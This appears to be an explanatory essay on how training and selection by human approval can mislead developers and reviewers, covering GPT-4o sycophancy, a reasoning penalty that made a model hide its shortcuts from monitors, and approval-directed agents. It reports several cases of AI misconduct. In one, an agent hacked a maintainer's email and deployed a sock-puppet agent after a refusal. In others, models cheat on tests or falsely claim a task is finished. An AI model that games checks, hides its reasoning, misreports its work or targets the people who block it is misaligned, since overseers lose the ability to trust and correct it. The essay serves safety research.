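By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

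This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer that has many other checks in place. It is weak evidence of how quickly this happens, because OpenAI did not publish how much weight the ratings had or how much the flattery increased. Other parts of the update, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations, may also have contributed to the flattery.

The quick withdrawal shows how useful it is to control the optimization process. But flattery is easy to notice, and an update that made wrong answers more convincing might have stayed in use much longer.

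### Many entries on a public leaderboard

Selection by approval can also happen without training. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, before choosing which result to make public.

If a developer enters 20 equally good variants and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest-rated variant will on average appear 19 points better than it is. As with advertisements, fresh votes would remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from features that attract votes without making the answers better, such as length or friendliness.

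### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the run's figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

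Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. This gives a fooled fraction of 0.28 for a monitor that catches only the shortcuts a model mentions.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, those the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only 10%. The penalty would then have hidden many more shortcuts than it prevented.

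In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though the increase in shortcuts may have had other causes. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

An automatic penalty caused the damage in this case, and no human rater was involved. The case is still relevant to human approval because people who review a model's work often rely on the model's own account of what it did.

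### Approval as a score and approval as permission

An AI agent may also have to ask a person for permission before it runs a command or sends a payment. The evidence on training doesn't apply directly to these requests.

| | Approval as a training score | Permission for single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The training algorithm | Often nobody, sometimes the agent |
| Number of attempts | Thousands to millions | Only the requests a person sees |
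| Main danger | A bad habit spreads through many outputs | One harmful action gets through |
| Closest evidence | Reward models, AI judges, Wen's evaluators | Phishing, rare items in visual searches, permission prompts |

A permission system can fail even without adversarial search. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who approves 86% of the dangerous requests would let one through about every six days. Doubling the share the reviewer catches would lengthen that interval only to about seven days. With the original reviewer, training the agent to make dangerous requests a hundredth as often would lengthen it to about 19 months.

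Reviewers are a weak defence against an agent that often proposes harmful actions, but they can still add some protection when such actions are rare. Phishing tests are too pessimistic a guide for a well-behaved agent, because every test message is fake.

An agent can also search for approval while it works. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from a Toronto lecture by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing website GitHub. The project's maintainer was an obstacle to the agent.

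The agent hid evidence of what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. This one example shows that an agent may respond to a refusal by targeting the person who refused, but not how often agents do this.

People's decisions to approve or reject an AI system's requests can also become a training signal. If a developer trains the next model on these decisions, it will make more of the kinds of requests that people approved, including any they should have rejected. As with audits, it helps to keep some of the decisions out of training.

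### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the five-step argument to a plan for making very powerful AI safe. Under this plan, AI agents would do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues think the results could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

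Training on human feedback teaches agents to produce research that looks correct to reviewers. Reviewers can correct only the errors they notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be the hardest to catch. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make, and may produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

The argument applies mainly to tasks that have no clear standard of success and where people's judgement is systematically flawed. People can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though that task has no precise standard. It is far harder for them to judge what experiments on today's models imply about a much more capable one.

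Combining results adds another source of error. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 10%. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

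In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in AI safety, a mistaken assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

The main weakness of the argument is that it shows which errors survive review but not how many. Suppose a body of human research contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 60, while the equivalent AI research contains 30 and they catch 9. Reviewers miss 70% of the AI's errors and 40% of the human ones, yet only 21 AI errors survive, compared with 40 human errors. Nobody has measured these numbers for safety research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could end up with more errors.

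Bowkis and colleagues have evidence that current models misrepresent their work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. The researchers acknowledge that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures are better evidence of the pressure to look successful than of whether reviewers can resist it.

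### Whether checking is easier than producing

Optimists reply that people can check work they couldn't do themselves. For example, someone who can't find the two prime factors of a large number can check a proposed pair with one multiplication. When the whole work is too hard to check, another AI system can point out a flaw or divide the work into parts, so the person has less to judge.

Experiments support this view. OpenAI's most successful verifier was a hundredth the size of the model it checked, and adding a critic kept a frozen judge useful for longer. In Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared human supervision of more intelligent systems to asking a five-year-old to supervise a tough adult. These results count against his analogy, because a weak supervisor with good information and tools can do better than it suggests, at least in school mathematics.

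But even if a typical answer is easy to check, an answer selected by a search may be hard to check. Multiplying two proposed factors will expose a wrong pair, however long someone searched for it. A search for research reports that a reader will approve, however, will favour those whose flaws the reader misses. The optimistic view is therefore strongest where an exact check exists.

Bowkis and colleagues note that even when the work is divided, some parts will still need difficult judgements, and somebody must work out how the uncertainties in the parts are related before combining them. They accept that division is useful whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that holds for safety research.

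Someone who thinks the problem is hard does not necessarily think it is hopeless. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, signalled strong disagreement.

### Whether agents should aim for approval at all

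A more radical position is that developers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to get a high evaluation. Alignment researchers have debated this since 2022. An agent with that goal has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and a large enough set of plans will contain some that work. Improving the evaluator doesn't remove the conflict, because one part of the system is still trying to fool another.

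A student who wants to understand chemistry and one who wants high marks may behave alike for years. Their behavior diverges when the second student discovers that the examiner never checks the calculations, a discovery that is no use to the first. On this view, an agent that cared about the intended result would likewise avoid plans that merely looked good, because they would not achieve it.

This position is compatible with using graders in training. A training algorithm can use a score to shape a model without making the model want the score, just as marks can help a student become interested in chemistry. Experiments with frozen judges show that training finds answers that pass, but they can't show whether the trained model wants to pass.

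Nobody knows how to give a model the intended goal reliably. Developers need some way to check whether they have succeeded, and that check is another evaluation that may contain errors. An agent that has the intended goal can still overestimate one of its own plans, as people do when they talk themselves into a bad idea. Considering only a few sensible plans reduces that risk, but the agent may miss the best one.

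Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case of the problem, because it picks the highest-scoring output regardless of the model's goals. A developer who accepts the radical position would have reason to use it sparingly, even with a model whose goals seemed good.

### Christiano's proposal and his warning

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length.

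Approval-directed agents are attractive because their mistakes should be easier to correct. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from reaching the goal. An approval-directed agent would resist only if it expected the overseer to approve of resisting. The overseer could also improve the instructions between actions, before a small mistake became a large one. MONA, which rewards a step for its foreseeable usefulness, uses a similar idea.

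An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected rating depends heavily on its overseer's judgement. If it compares enough actions, the one it chooses may be one the overseer would rate wrongly. The original proposal partly addresses this by asking for considered judgement. RLHF usually relies on a model's prediction of a fairly quick rating, which is easier to obtain. Its failures therefore don't show that the original proposal would fail, but they do show how far the judgement developers can obtain in practice falls short of what the proposal requires.

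By November 2026, Christiano was warning about the methods he had helped create. Field reports that, in his lectures, Christiano said training rewards models for high scores and doesn't teach them to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him saying that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

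In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

The measurements of fixed gatekeepers support the first part of his warning, that training on a flawed score can reward gaming it. They aren't enough to estimate the probability of a takeover, which also depends on how fast AI improves, what goals the resulting systems have and whether governments intervene.

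Experience with existing models gives some grounds for optimism. Developers have trained language models partly on human approval for years, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considered most current ones "pretty well aligned". He remained very worried about future models. His favourable impression depends on people being able to recognize bad behaviour, which will become harder as models take on work that people can't check.
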